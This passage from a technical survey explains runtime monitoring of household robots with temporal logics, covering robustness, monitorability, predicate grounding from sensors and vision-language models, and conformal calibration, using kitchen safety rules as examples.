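At three seconds the upper bound drops below zero, so the monitor can raise the alarm without waiting for the rest of the trip. The monitor can also confirm early that the burner requirement is met. The lower bound becomes positive as soon as the robot switches the burner off, because "eventually" requires the condition to hold at only one moment.

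As readings arrive, the upper bound can only fall and the lower bound can only rise, so the upper bound never recovers, however carefully the robot carries the cup after the third second. An LTLf automaton has the same problem because it cannot leave its Violated state. A past-time rule with a moving window, such as H[0,6](tilt < 15), recovers once the bad reading is more than six seconds old.

### Memory and computing time

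The monitor spends most of its computation finding a minimum or maximum over a moving window. At 20 readings a second, the burner's 120-second window holds about 2,400 readings, and a naive monitor would scan all of them at every step. Deshmukh and colleagues instead use an algorithm by Lemire that keeps only the readings that could still become the minimum.

Suppose the margins 9, 4, 6, 8 and 2 arrive in turn and the window holds three readings. When the 4 arrives, the monitor deletes the 9 from its list, because the 4 is smaller and will stay in the window longer. It keeps the 6 and the 8, since either could become the minimum after the 4 expires. When the 2 arrives, the 4 leaves the window, and the monitor deletes the 6 and the 8. The oldest value on the list is always the current minimum. Updating the list takes at most three comparisons per reading on average, however long the window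 is. The list can grow as long as the window, but only if the margins keep rising.

Some rules with no time limit need even less memory. For □(tilt < 15), the monitor stores only the smallest margin so far. Deshmukh and colleagues proved that rules of the form □(on → ◇off) also need only a fixed amount of memory. For □◇φ, the monitor stores nothing, because the robustness of the run so far equals that of φ at the latest reading. De Giacomo and Vardi's result about □◇check is the yes-or-no version of this.

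A monitor can also use a clock instead of storing a window of readings. In *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026) translate STL rules into automata with a clock, so the memory consists of automaton states and clock values. They designed this for training robots by reward, but a burner monitor could use the same idea to store one timer instead of 2,400 readings.

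In tests, these monitors have needed little computing time. Deshmukh and colleagues tested nine rules on simulated robots that students had programmed for an online course. Full recalculation at every step took roughly 45 to 84 times as long as their algorithm for eight of the rules, and about 13 times as long for the ninth. Yamaguchi and colleagues report about half a millisecond per reading for RTAMT's slowest configuration on a desktop processor. RTAMT's C++ version ran about ten times faster than the Python one in a test with windows of up to a million steps. At half a millisecond each, twenty rules would take 10 of the 50 milliseconds between readings at 20 readings a second. The cameras and the perception program add further delay.

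*STLCG++* (Kapoor, Mizuta and colleagues, 2025) evaluates all the time steps of a recorded trajectory in parallel. On a graphics processor, this cut computing time by about 95% or 85%, depending on the software library, compared with an earlier tool that went step by step. The method suits training and motion planning, where the whole trajectory is available at once. A monitor gains little from it because readings arrive one at a time. Memory use also grows with the square of the trajectory's length, or with its cube for "until", so an "until" rule over 2,400 readings could require more than 13 billion entries.

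### What the worst moment hides

For an "always" rule, robustness is the margin at the worst moment. If the tilt limit is 15 degrees, a cup that tilts to 18 degrees for a twentieth of a second and one that stays there for half a minute both score −3, although the second spills far more. *Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Smooth Cumulative Quantitative Semantics* (2019) criticises the standard definition for ignoring all but the most critical moment. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic*, add that the standard definition can't distinguish one brief glitch from repeated violations.

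STL can still limit how long a condition lasts without a break. One rule that Deshmukh and colleagues tested, ◇[0,60] □[0,5](bump_right ∨ bump_left), detects a robot that presses against an obstacle for five continuous seconds. It would miss a robot that bumps into things twenty times for a second each.

Limits on total time are harder to express in STL. Chen and colleagues give the example of an electrical standard that allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for a total of no more than 1.6 milliseconds in any minute. For sampled signals, a formula could express this limit by listing every combination of readings that reaches the required total, so their claim that no STL formula can express it is too strong. But even choosing 10 readings out of 20 gives 184,756 combinations, which makes writing the rule this way impractical.

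Robustness also compares margins measured in different units. In an example from *Arithmetic-Geometric Mean Robustness for Control from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019), a robot must keep its position above 5 and its battery above 30. At position 6 and battery 80, the margins are 1 and 50, and the combined robustness is the smaller one, 1. It stays at 1 for every battery level from 31 to 100. Chalupa, Henzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Quantitative Monitoring of Signal First-Order Logic*, point out that a number that comes from comparing different units has no direct physical meaning. For example, if the cup has 2 degrees to spare and the burner has 30 seconds, the cup seems closer to a violation, but if the timer counts in minutes, the burner's margin becomes 0.5 and the burner seems closer.

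The usual remedy is to divide each margin by the range of its quantity, but a poorly chosen range causes its own distortion. *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models* (2023) combines a condition on a car's speed with one on its engine revolutions. The speed margin is a comfortable 45 out of a possible 50, but dividing it by 2,100, the largest possible margin for the revolutions, shrinks it to about 0.02.

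Scaling does not affect whether the monitor raises an alarm, because dividing a margin by a positive number never changes its sign. It does matter when a monitor warns of small margins or ranks violations by severity.

### Adding a signal that accumulates

An engineer can still check totals by calculating them outside the formula and giving the monitor the result as another signal, like the burner's timer. Suppose the raw chicken repeatedly spends ten minutes on the counter in one afternoon, and the limit is 90 minutes in total. If "warm" is the total number of minutes out of the refrigerator, the rule is □(warm ≤ 90). The chicken reaches the limit after nine spells, and the monitor raises the alarm during the tenth.

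Robustness is now useful throughout the afternoon. After five spells it is 40, the number of minutes left. Reporting only the worst moment causes no problem here, because the total never falls and so its latest value is always its worst. A more careful signal would measure accumulated heat, for example by adding up the number of degrees above refrigerator temperature for each minute.

A bump counter works the same way. It goes up by one whenever a contact begins. RTAMT can detect the start of a contact with an operator that is true when a condition changes from false to true. With a limit of five, the robot that bumps into things twenty times would score −15.

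Some researchers have extended the logic to handle accumulation. Chen and colleagues add an operator that requires a condition to hold for a minimum total time within a window. To allow at most 90 minutes on the counter in any six hours, an engineer would require at least 270 of the 360 minutes in the refrigerator. *Control Synthesis using Signal Temporal Logic Specifications with Integral and Derivative Predicates* (2021) adds a predicate that compares the sum of a signal over an interval with a threshold. Such extensions keep the whole rule in one formula, but the monitoring tool has to support them. The robustness of Chen and colleagues' operator is also in the units of the inner condition, so if that condition is a temperature limit, the score is in degrees and doesn't show how many minutes are left.

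STL cannot express rules such as "after a disturbance, return to the earlier value" because it has no way to refer back to a particular reading. Chalupa and colleagues use a more expressive logic for such rules. An ordinary STL predicate can also make the comparison if a separate program saves the earlier value and supplies it as a signal.

An added signal puts part of the rule outside the formula, so someone has to foresee which quantity will build up and decide when to reset the total. If the total resets with every task, a robot can take the chicken out in twelve separate tasks without the total ever passing ten minutes. Sensor errors also last longer. A false tilt reading distorts the margin at one moment, but if the robot counts a bump twice, the extra bump stays in the total until the next reset.

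## Which harmful sequences a monitor can and cannot detect

A monitor can store part of a robot's past in automaton states, timers and running totals. Many safety checks store none of it and allow or block a proposed action based only on that action and the current observation. These checks can't detect harm that arises only from a sequence of actions, even if the robot has excellent cameras.

### Two histories with the same last moment

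Suppose a robot is about to pick up a clean bowl, and compare two ways it could have got there:

| Time | History A | History B |
|---|---|---|
| 0:10 | Washes the gripper | Touches raw chicken |
| 0:40 | Touches raw chicken | Washes the gripper |
| 1:30 | Is about to pick up a clean bowl | Is about to pick up a clean bowl |
| Result | Contaminated bowl | Clean bowl |

If the chicken left no visible mark, the observation and the proposed action at 1:30 are the same in both histories. The answer from a check without memory depends only on those two inputs, so it is also the same. The check either blocks a robot that washed properly or allows one that didn't. A larger model or more training data would not help, because the difference between A and B isn't in the input. At best, the check could estimate how common history A is. If one such pickup in twenty follows an unwashed contact, it could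 report a 5% risk for every such pickup.

The same argument applies to measured quantities. *Scenario Generation for Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Probably Approximately Safe Guarantees* (2026) gives the example of a vehicle whose average speed over a set period exceeds a limit. Two cars may both be travelling at 50 km/h now, even though one averaged 45 km/h over the last minute and the other averaged 70 km/h.

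A monitor can enforce some rules by remembering which events happened but not their order. *Access Control By Tracking Shallow Execution History* (Fong, 2004) ranks security monitors by the information they keep, with memoryless checks at the bottom. A monitor that keeps only the set of past events can stop a consultant who has read one company's files from opening a competitor's. In a kitchen, it could enforce "fill the pot before lighting the stove". But it can't enforce the raw-meat rule, because histories A and B contain the same two events. Fong proved this limitation in general with a policy that allows four events only in the orders *abcd* and *badc*. To allow both, a monitor that keeps only the set must also allow *abdc*, because its memory is the same after *ab* as after *ba*.

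A per-step check that also receives the state of the raw-meat automaton can block contact with clean dishes whenever that state is Exposed. *ManiGuard* pairs the state of the world with the monitor's memory in this way, and *LANTERN* (2026) does the same to train agents by reward. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) also derives, for each automaton state, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays in that state.

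The reply is correct, and the two kinds of check are equivalent for any rule with a finite automaton. But another program now has to store the automaton state and update it at every step, including steps that look harmless. If a designer runs that program only when the robot proposes something risky, it will miss the chicken at 0:40, and the check will allow the pickup at 1:30.

### When a partial run settles the verdict

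A monitor with memory still has only the run so far, so its verdict has to allow for everything that could happen next. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart (2007), in *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, base their verdicts on two definitions from earlier work by Kupferman and Vardi:

- A *bad prefix* is a partial trace after which no continuation can satisfy the rule.
- A *good prefix* is a partial trace after which every continuation satisfies the rule.

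The monitor reports *false* after a bad prefix, *true* after a good prefix, and *inconclusive* otherwise. Take the rule ¬light U fill, which requires the robot to fill a pot and not light the stove until then. The verdict is inconclusive until the robot either lights the stove, which makes it false, or fills the pot, which makes it true. The monitor can then stop, because nothing later can change the verdict. Bauer and colleagues argue that a monitor with only two verdicts would be misleading, since "no violation" could mean either that the robot has permanently satisfied the rule or that it may still break it.

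In *The good, the bad, and the ugly, but how ugly is ugly?*, Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart split "inconclusive" into "will possibly violate" and "will possibly conform". If a robot must turn off every burner it lights, the verdict is "will possibly violate" while any burner is lit and "will possibly conform" while all are off. An LTLf automaton already makes this distinction through its accepting states.

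A bad prefix can occur before anything visibly goes wrong. Suppose a second rule forbids the robot from touching the stove controls after it switches on the child lock. If the robot switches on the lock while a burner is lit, it has broken neither rule yet, but it can no longer satisfy both. A monitor for the combined formula reports false at that step, while separate monitors for the two rules stay inconclusive. Bauer and colleagues acknowledge that users may find it harder to understand why such an early verdict is correct.

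### Safety, liveness and monitorability

Whether a violation always produces a bad prefix depends on the rule. Alpern and Schneider's *Defining Liveness* (1985) gives the standard definitions. A rule is a *safety property* if every run that breaks it has a bad prefix, so there is an identifiable point after which the run can't be repaired. It is a *liveness property* if it has no bad prefixes, so any partial run can still be continued to satisfy it. The paper also proves that every rule combines a safety property with a liveness property. For example, ¬light U fill combines "don't light the stove before filling the pot" with "fill the pot eventually".

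These terms don't match everyday usage. Leaving a burner on forever is dangerous, but the rule against it is a liveness property. For a robot that runs with no set end, the kitchen rules fall out as follows:

| Rule | Kind of property | Possible verdicts during the run |
|---|---|---|
| Wash between raw food and clean dishes | Safety | False, inconclusive |
| Fill the pot, and don't light the stove before then | Safety and liveness combined | True, false, inconclusive |
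| Check the stove at least once | Liveness | True, inconclusive |
| Turn off every burner eventually | Liveness | Inconclusive only |
| Turn off every burner within 120 seconds | Safety | False, inconclusive |

In principle, a monitor can therefore detect most sequence-only harm. Rules against doing steps in the wrong order, ending a condition too early or exceeding a total are safety properties. A rule that requires a follow-up step is a safety property only if it sets a deadline.

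Bauer and colleagues call a partial trace *ugly* if no continuation can lead to a verdict of true or false. A rule is *monitorable* if it has no ugly prefixes. "Turn off every burner eventually" isn't monitorable, because its verdict is always inconclusive. *Four-valued monitorability of ω-regular languages* (2020) points out that a prefix can have an inconclusive verdict without being ugly. For example, the verdict on ¬light U fill is inconclusive before the robot touches the pot or the stove, but the next step could settle it.

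Reasonable-looking rules often fail this test. Bauer and colleagues built monitors for 97 formulas from a survey of software specifications, and for 43 of them the monitor had a single state that always output "inconclusive". The other 54 were monitorable, and their monitors were small, with about as many states as the formula had symbols.

Even a monitorable rule can have violations that never trigger an alarm. An abstract example from Bauer and colleagues can be read as a rule about supervision. Until someone shuts the robot down, it must be supervised or idle, and if nobody ever does, it must always be supervised. A robot that sits idle and unsupervised forever breaks this rule. But at every moment a later shutdown could still satisfy the rule, so the monitor never reports false. With a safety property, a correct monitor that runs long enough catches every violation in the trace.

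### Why a deadline makes "eventually" checkable

If a rule says only that a robot must eventually turn off a burner, a robot that has left it on for eight hours can still satisfy the rule by turning it off in the ninth. With a limit of 120 seconds, the trace becomes a bad prefix as soon as the limit passes with the burner still on. Henzinger (1992) explains in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a promise to respond *soon* has much in common with a safety property because time always moves forward. Schneider (2000) makes the same point about computer security in *Enforceable Security Policies*. No monitor can enforce a rule that nobody is denied a resource forever, but adding a maximum waiting time makes the rule a safety property.

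Someone has to choose the time limit that a monitor checks. Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi (2012) observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to mean "within some limit" without knowing what the limit is. They propose a logical operator with that meaning, which is useful for analysing a design in advance. But a monitor can't use it to detect that a burner has been left on too long, because even after an hour the burner could still be within the unknown limit.

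The monitor also needs a clock that runs independently of the sensors. If it counts time by camera frames and the camera freezes, its count never reaches 120 seconds and the alarm never sounds.

The alternative is to treat the end of the run as the deadline, as LTLf does, though for a burner an alarm at that point would be far too late. *LTLf and LDLf Monitoring* (De Giacomo, De Masellis and colleagues, 2014) adapts the verdicts to runs that end. *The Infinite, in Finite Time* (2026) argues for keeping the infinite-run meaning of formulas even when monitoring, which suits a household robot that stays on for months.

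### Suspicion, violation and irreversible harm

A correct alarm can come too late to help. In *StepSafe*, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a monitor for software agents that run on language models, and had another language model mark three steps in each unsafe training run. The *signal* is the first step at which the risk is observable, the *boundary* is the step that breaks the rule, and the *last preventable step* is the latest one at which intervening still prevents the harm. They occur in that order, though they can coincide.

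On a robot the order can be different. Suppose the burner has a ten-minute limit, and a towel lies beside it:

| Moment | Contaminated bowl | Burner next to a towel |
|---|---|---|
| The risk becomes visible | 1:28, the unwashed gripper reaches for the bowl | 0:40, the robot lights the burner |
| The robot breaks the rule | 1:30, the gripper touches the bowl | 10:40, the time limit passes |
| Harm becomes irreversible | 7:00, someone eats from the bowl | 6:00, the towel catches fire |

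An alarm at 1:30 comes after the bowl is contaminated but leaves more than five minutes to keep anyone from eating from it. De Giacomo and colleagues show how to write "compensation" rules that apply only after another rule has been broken, such as "if the bowl is contaminated, wash it before serving". The burner alarm at 10:40 is just as correct, but it comes more than four minutes after the fire started. The ten-minute limit was only a guess about when a burner becomes dangerous, and it was too long in this case.

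Momentum can cause the same problem. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot that is still within its position limit but moving too fast to stop before crossing it. The trace isn't yet a bad prefix, because the definition includes every logically possible continuation, even one where the robot stops instantly. Bauer and colleagues' monitor reports a violation at the first bad prefix, so its alarm may come too late to keep the robot within the limit. An earlier alarm would need a model of how the robot moves.

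Raising the alarm at the first sign of risk also causes problems, because it would stop safe runs. A robot that stopped whenever it touched raw chicken couldn't cook it. Gu and colleagues compared several monitors on software tasks, and the two that let the fewest violations through also flagged 59% and 65% of the safe runs. The smaller version of their own monitor first intervened at the last preventable step or one step before it in 59% of unsafe runs, earlier in about 20%, and too late or not at all in 21%. It checks each action before the agent carries it out, so it can still prevent the harm at the last preventable step. A robot monitor that reads only completed contacts would report the bowl after the gripper had touched it.

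### Harm outside the rules or the trace

The argument about histories A and B also applies to monitors with perfect memory. A monitor's verdict depends only on its rules and the trace, so two runs with the same trace get the same verdict even if one injures someone.

Most obviously, a monitor misses hazards that no rule describes. Suppose a robot cleans a sink with bleach and later pours in an acidic descaler, which releases chlorine gas. If no rule mentions the combination, the monitor won't flag it, and rule sets in practice are never complete. Someone who knows the rules may also cause harm that they don't cover.

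Small gaps in a monitor's coverage matter more the longer a robot runs. *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) analyses how risk builds up for software agents, whose individually permitted actions can also combine into an unacceptable state. If each safety-critical opportunity has at least a probability ε of harm, given no harm so far, the chance of getting through *n* of them safely is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, that chance is at most 37% for 1,000 opportunities. This assumes the risk never falls below ε, which may not be true if people keep improving the rules.

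The trace can omit relevant facts even when every sensor works correctly. For example, a person might wipe the counter with a cloth that has touched raw chicken while the robot is charging in another room. *Runtime Verification via Rational Monitor with Imperfect Information* (2024) adds an "undefined" verdict for cases where no continuation of the visible trace can show whether the rule is satisfied or violated. This is more useful than "inconclusive" because the operator then knows that waiting won't help. But the designer still has to know which facts the sensors miss.

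A finite automaton can't count without limit. Suppose that before serving a roast, the robot must remove every skewer it put in. An automaton with 100 states can't distinguish 101 different counts, so at least two counts must share a state. The monitor would then treat a roast with no skewers left like one that still has some. This limit matters little in a kitchen, because an engineer can add an ordinary counter outside the automaton, as with the running total for the chicken.

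A monitor can also miss harm that is spread across separate traces. One robot turns raw chicken with a pair of tongs and puts them back in the drawer, and another robot later uses the tongs to serve salad. Neither trace contains a violation. A single robot's monitor can miss the same harm if it restarts overnight and returns to the Clear state while the tongs are still dirty. Saving the monitor's state and combining the robots' records would solve both problems, provided the records also identify the tongs. Combining the records can be difficult if the robots' clocks are out of sync, because the order of events may be unclear. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) extends the three verdicts to systems where several processes run at once, but the monitor still needs access to all their events, which it may not have if the robots belong to different companies.

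Finally, some rules concern more than one run. "Spill at most one cup in a hundred" limits a rate, so no single run can satisfy or violate it, but a program can estimate the rate from the logs of many runs.

Rules about what a robot *would* have done are harder still to monitor. Suppose a robot's routine must not reveal whether its owners are away. Leaving the curtains closed one morning reveals their absence only if the robot would have opened them had the owners been home, and the trace doesn't show what it would have done. Schneider shows that no monitor that watches a single run can enforce this kind of rule exactly. Such a monitor can enforce a stricter rule, such as opening the curtains at eight every day, but then the robot can't leave them closed for someone who wants to sleep in.

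## Turning sensor data into the facts a monitor checks

The raw-meat automaton gives correct verdicts only if its inputs correctly record when the gripper touched raw food, touched a clean dish or was washed. In a simulator, the monitor can read these facts directly. On a physical robot, another program must infer them from cameras, joint readings and perhaps a force sensor, a step called *predicate grounding*.

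### What a real robot can measure

Some predicates need only a joint reading. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) uses the gripper reading to detect when the robots in DROID, a large collection of recordings of real robot arms, are holding something. An object counts as held when the reading is above 0.5, and as released when the reading later falls below 0.15. This is simple and fast, although a gripper that closes on air would also count as holding something.

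Joint readings don't show what the gripper holds. A force sensor can detect that the arm is pressing on something, but it can't distinguish raw chicken from a clean bowl. Telling them apart takes a camera, but the gripper often blocks the camera's view of the point of contact. *Bridging Semantics and Physics with Constrained LLMs* (2026) measured how accurately a real robot located objects and found larger errors in clutter and when one object partly hid another. The system could also confuse containers that looked alike.

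A detector trained for one scene can work well. *Composing Learned Robot Behaviors with Temporal Logic at Runtime* (2026) trained a predicate detector on 130 recorded demonstrations of a robot arm pouring from a box of crackers into two bowls. Using the detector's output, the robot followed a repeating temporal-logic instruction for three full cycles in all five trials. But a household monitor needs facts about many more objects.

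### How small errors grow over a run

Suppose a rule forbids a certain kind of contact, and the detector wrongly reports that contact in 1% of frames. A 30-second run at 20 frames a second has 600 frames, so it averages six false detections. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 99.8%. To keep that chance below 5%, the detector could be wrong in only about one frame in 11,700.

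In a rule with memory, the effect of an error depends on which predicate is wrong. If the detector falsely reports raw food, the raw-meat automaton moves to Exposed and stays there until the next wash, so a single bad frame can cause a false alarm several minutes later when the gripper reaches for a clean bowl. A false report of a wash is more dangerous because it moves the automaton to Clear while the gripper is still dirty, so the monitor raises no alarm when the gripper contaminates a bowl.

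Real errors are rarely independent, because neighbouring frames look almost the same. A reflection that causes a detection error in one frame may keep causing it for a full second. If errors came in blocks of 20 frames, the same run would have only 30 independent chances of an error. The risk of a false alarm would fall to 26%, but the longer errors would be harder to filter out.

Facts can also change on their way to the monitor. In *A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification*, Ferguson, Logan and Standefer (2026) model messages that repeat, disappear, arrive out of order or contain wrong values. They note that messages from the Mars Science Laboratory sometimes arrive out of order. Repeated frames don't affect the raw-meat rule, because a second copy leaves the automaton in the same state. But if "raw" and "wash" swap places, the verdict on the next clean dish can change. Even repetition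 affects the rule that a robot must draw back on the step after bumping a door, because a second copy of the bump delays the required step.

Because errors build up in this way, the false-alarm rate per run matters more than the rate per frame. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) describes a failure monitor for vision-language-action models and counts a false positive if the alarm sounds at any time during a successful run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) describes a monitor that raises the alarm only after accumulating enough evidence over many frames, to limit false alarms over the whole run, however long it lasts.

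### Waiting for several frames to agree

The simplest filter is a *persistence window*, which accepts a fact only after it has held for several frames in a row. With the same independent 1% error rate, even a short window makes a large difference:

| Consecutive frames required | Chance of a false alarm in 600 frames | Added delay at 20 frames a second |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.8% | None |
| 2 | About 6% | 0.05 s |
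| 3 | 0.06% | 0.1 s |
| 5 | Below 0.00001% | 0.2 s |

Monitors need such time windows even in simulation. Huang and colleagues found that a grasp could register as lost for one frame although the object never left the gripper, so their monitor waits five frames before accepting that a grasp has begun or ended. It ignores forbidden contact until the contact has lasted more than 20 frames, or just over a second, and applies the same limit to the spread of contamination.

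The 20-frame limit makes the monitor miss short events. For example, a robot can touch raw chicken for half a second without the monitor treating the gripper as contaminated. To test the limit for forbidden contact, Huang and colleagues compared the monitor's verdicts with human judgements of 100 cases. The two agreed in every case for limits of up to 20 frames, but in only 75% of cases at 40 frames. This is good evidence against a longer limit, but weaker evidence against a shorter one, because 81 of the 100 cases were violations that the monitor had already flagged, so the sample contained few of the brief contacts that it ignores.

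Requiring a detection in every frame of a window can also make the monitor miss real contacts. If the detector has an independent 10% chance of missing the contact in each frame, it has only an 11% chance of reporting all 21 frames of a contact that lasts just long enough to count. Requiring any 15 of the 21 frames would raise the chance of catching that contact to 99.7%. Neither rule prevents a false alarm from a reflection that lasts two seconds.

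The best window for each predicate depends on which error is worse. For the raw-meat rule, an engineer could accept "raw" after two or three frames but require a much longer and clearer signal for "wash". The monitor would then raise more false alarms but miss fewer contaminated dishes.

### Vision-language models as predicate detectors

A general vision-language model can answer a question such as "Is the robot holding a bowl?" from a camera image, so adding a predicate requires only a new question instead of a new detector. The answers are reliable for some predicates and poor for others.

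*ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) used such models to supply yes-or-no facts to a planning program. In pictures of coloured blocks, the stronger models were almost perfect at judging whether one block was on another or to its left. In a simulated home, even the strongest stayed below 90% accuracy when judging whether objects were next to each other, open or within reach. One episode could require 120 answers, and if each had a 99% chance of being right, with independent errors, all 120 would be right in only 30% of episodes. The planner solved 46% of the block tasks on average and 5% of the household tasks. *SYMBOLIZER* (2026) similarly found that models detect objects far more reliably than the relations between them.

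Vision-language models are particularly weak at estimating distances. In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure*, Saccon, Faraci and colleagues (2026) photographed 151 tabletop scenes and gave each model a list of possible object names. GPT 5.4 correctly named 95.9% of the objects, but its estimates of their distance from the camera had a median error of 15 centimetres. The best model on distance, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was off by almost 10 centimetres. Neither is accurate enough to determine whether a gripper is touching a bowl.

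Better models may not fully solve this. *EmbodimentSemantic* (Jaber et al., 2026) explains that an object can look large in a single image because it is big or because it is close, and the image alone may not show which. Saccon and colleagues instead use the language model only to name objects, and they take the distances from a depth camera.

Models also have trouble judging whether a robot's action succeeded. *PLanAR* (2026) reports real-robot sorting trials in which systems built on GPT-5.2 or Qwen-VL-Max almost never succeeded, mainly because the models could not reliably check the state of the task. Gemini Flash did best. *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026) tested how well models classify the outcomes of robot runs, including different kinds of failure. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, averaged 51.6% and labelled most successful runs as failed grasps. Newer models may do better,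 but a monitor would need far higher accuracy than this.

Asking a model the same question several times helps only if the errors differ. The system in *Robot Planning and Situation Handling with Active Perception* (2026) words each question in five ways and takes the majority answer. If each answer were wrong 10% of the time, independently, the majority would be wrong 0.9% of the time. But all five answers come from the same image. *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding* (2026) gives the example of a book that appears to be in the gripper but is only near it, and rewording the question wouldn't change that view. To address this problem, the active-perception system also asks the model whether the view is good enough and, if not, looks from another position.

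A monitor could also keep the uncertainty by tracking every automaton state that the evidence allows, much as the robot in the book example makes a plan that works whether or not it is holding the book. If the gripper may have touched raw chicken, the monitor would keep both Clear and Exposed and warn before the robot touches a clean bowl. The operator would get more warnings, but a single doubtful frame would no longer decide which state the monitor is in.

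### Setting an error margin with conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* uses a detector's past errors to set a margin for its future errors. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators developed it over several decades, according to *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021). The method works with any detector, including a neural network that nobody can interpret.

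The method needs n *calibration runs* that played no part in training and for which the true values are known. Each run gets a score that measures how wrong the detector was. To cover a new run with probability at least 1 − α, sort the scores from smallest to largest and take number

k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up.

Suppose a camera estimates the gap between the gripper and a bowl. Its largest overestimates in nine calibration runs, one per run, were 2, 3, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 20 millimetres. For 80% coverage, α is 0.2 and k is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the margin is the eighth-smallest overestimate, 12 millimetres. If the camera now estimates a gap of 30 millimetres, the monitor uses 18 millimetres as the lower bound.

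This works because the new run's score is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the combined ranking of old and new scores, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. For 90% coverage, k is 9 and the margin rises to 20 millimetres. For 95%, k would be 10, but there are only nine scores, so the method can't give a finite margin. Coverage of 95% requires at least 19 runs.

The argument requires the calibration runs and the new run to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information. Runs drawn at random from the same kitchens, with the same robot and policy, meet this condition. The guarantee can fail if the robot moves to a darker kitchen or gets a new policy that moves it differently. Frames from the same run resemble one another, so 600 of them still count as a single calibration run.

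Coverage is also an average over runs, so a monitor with 90% coverage overall could have 99% in bright kitchens and 60% in dim ones. The 2021 introduction notes that no method can guarantee the same coverage in every situation without further assumptions about the data.

### Using reference images as predicates

Kapoor and colleagues avoid building a separate detector for each predicate. In their *Embedding Temporal Logic* (ETL), an engineer defines a fact by choosing one or more reference images, for example of a gripper that holds nothing. A pretrained network, the encoder, converts every image into a list of numbers called an *embedding*. Images that the encoder treats as similar get embeddings that are close together. The predicate is true when

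min d(z, z_g) ≤ ε

Here z is the embedding of the current image, z_g is the embedding of a reference image, d is a distance measure and ε is a threshold. The minimum selects the closest reference image. ETL combines such predicates with the same operators as the earlier logics, including "always" and "until", and also has a robustness value.

In one example, the rule is that the gripper must always be empty, and the threshold is 0.409. Over four frames, the distance to the reference images rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. Only the fourth distance exceeds the threshold, by about 0.02, so the rule fails when the robot grasps the object.

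The threshold sets how similar an image has to be, and Kapoor and colleagues offer two ways to choose it. The first maximises the F1 score on labelled frames. F1 combines *precision*, the share of reported frames in which the fact is true, with *recall*, the share of true frames that the monitor reports. The second uses conformal prediction. Each calibration run's score is the largest distance among the frames in which the fact is true, so a threshold at least that large would have caught all those frames. With probability at least 1 − α, the resulting threshold catches every true frame in a new run.

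This guarantee covers only missed facts, so a threshold loose enough to make the predicate always true would also meet it. High recall is useful for "the gripper touches raw food", but it is the wrong goal for "the robot has washed the gripper", where the dangerous error is reporting a wash that didn't happen.

Kapoor and colleagues tested ETL on a simulated car that drives at constant speed and steers, on simulated robot arms, and on DROID recordings. The F1 scores below use the first type of threshold where they offer a choice:

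| Test | What the monitor detects | F1 | Order of events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated car | Reaching a goal | 0.85 | Correct in all test runs |
| Simulated car | Entering a forbidden zone | 0.80 | Not applicable |
| Simulated arm, stacking blocks | Success or failure | 0.90 | Not reported |
| Simulated arm, sorting blocks | Success or failure | 0.59 | Not reported |
| Simulated arm, pick and place | Grasping and placing | 0.96 | Correct in 24 of 24 runs |
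| DROID, 5 episodes | Phases of a task | 0.81 | Correct in 4 of 5 episodes |
| DROID, 15 episodes | Holding | 0.67 | Correct in 15 of 15 episodes |
| DROID, 15 episodes | Release | 0.26 | Same 15 episodes |

For the car's goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93 and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79, trading precision for recall as intended. For the forbidden zone, where missed detections matter most, it did not help, and recall went from 0.94 to 0.92. On the simulated arms, ETL's average F1 was 0.82, slightly above the 0.79 and 0.75 of two earlier methods that detect unusual images.

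The evidence from real robots is limited. The main DROID test has only five episodes, and ETL failed to identify the order in one because the phases looked too similar. The comparison model, Qwen2-VL-2B, got the order right in two of the five, but it is a small model from 2024, so the result is weak evidence of how ETL compares with current models. The encoder also came from a video model trained on DROID, so ETL may do worse on a robot whose recordings were not in the encoder's training data.

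The perfect order score in the 15-episode test is weak evidence that the monitor can check the order of actions. The release predicate had a recall of 1.0, but its precision and overall accuracy were both only 0.16, which implies that it was true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues explain that an open gripper approaching an object looks much like one that has just let go. Every test episode contained a grasp followed by a release, so a monitor that always reported this order would have scored 100%. A useful safety test would also include episodes in which the robot does things in the wrong order.

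### One calibration for a family of rules

ETL calibrates each predicate, but a guarantee for each one doesn't automatically carry over to a rule that combines several. If ten predicates each fail in up to 10% of runs, every run could contain at least one failure. Hoxha and colleagues address this problem for measured quantities. Their monitor estimates the robustness of past-time STL rules from images and gives a lower bound that holds with a chosen probability.

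The method starts from a fixed list of short temporal statements, such as "the way ahead has been clear for the last four steps". A neural network estimates the robustness of each statement directly from recent images, and these values form the *semantic basis*. In the tests, the basis has 70 entries, one for each combination of seven predicates, five time windows and two temporal operators ("always" and "at least once"). A user can then combine the statements with "and" and "or" to form new rules without retraining the network.

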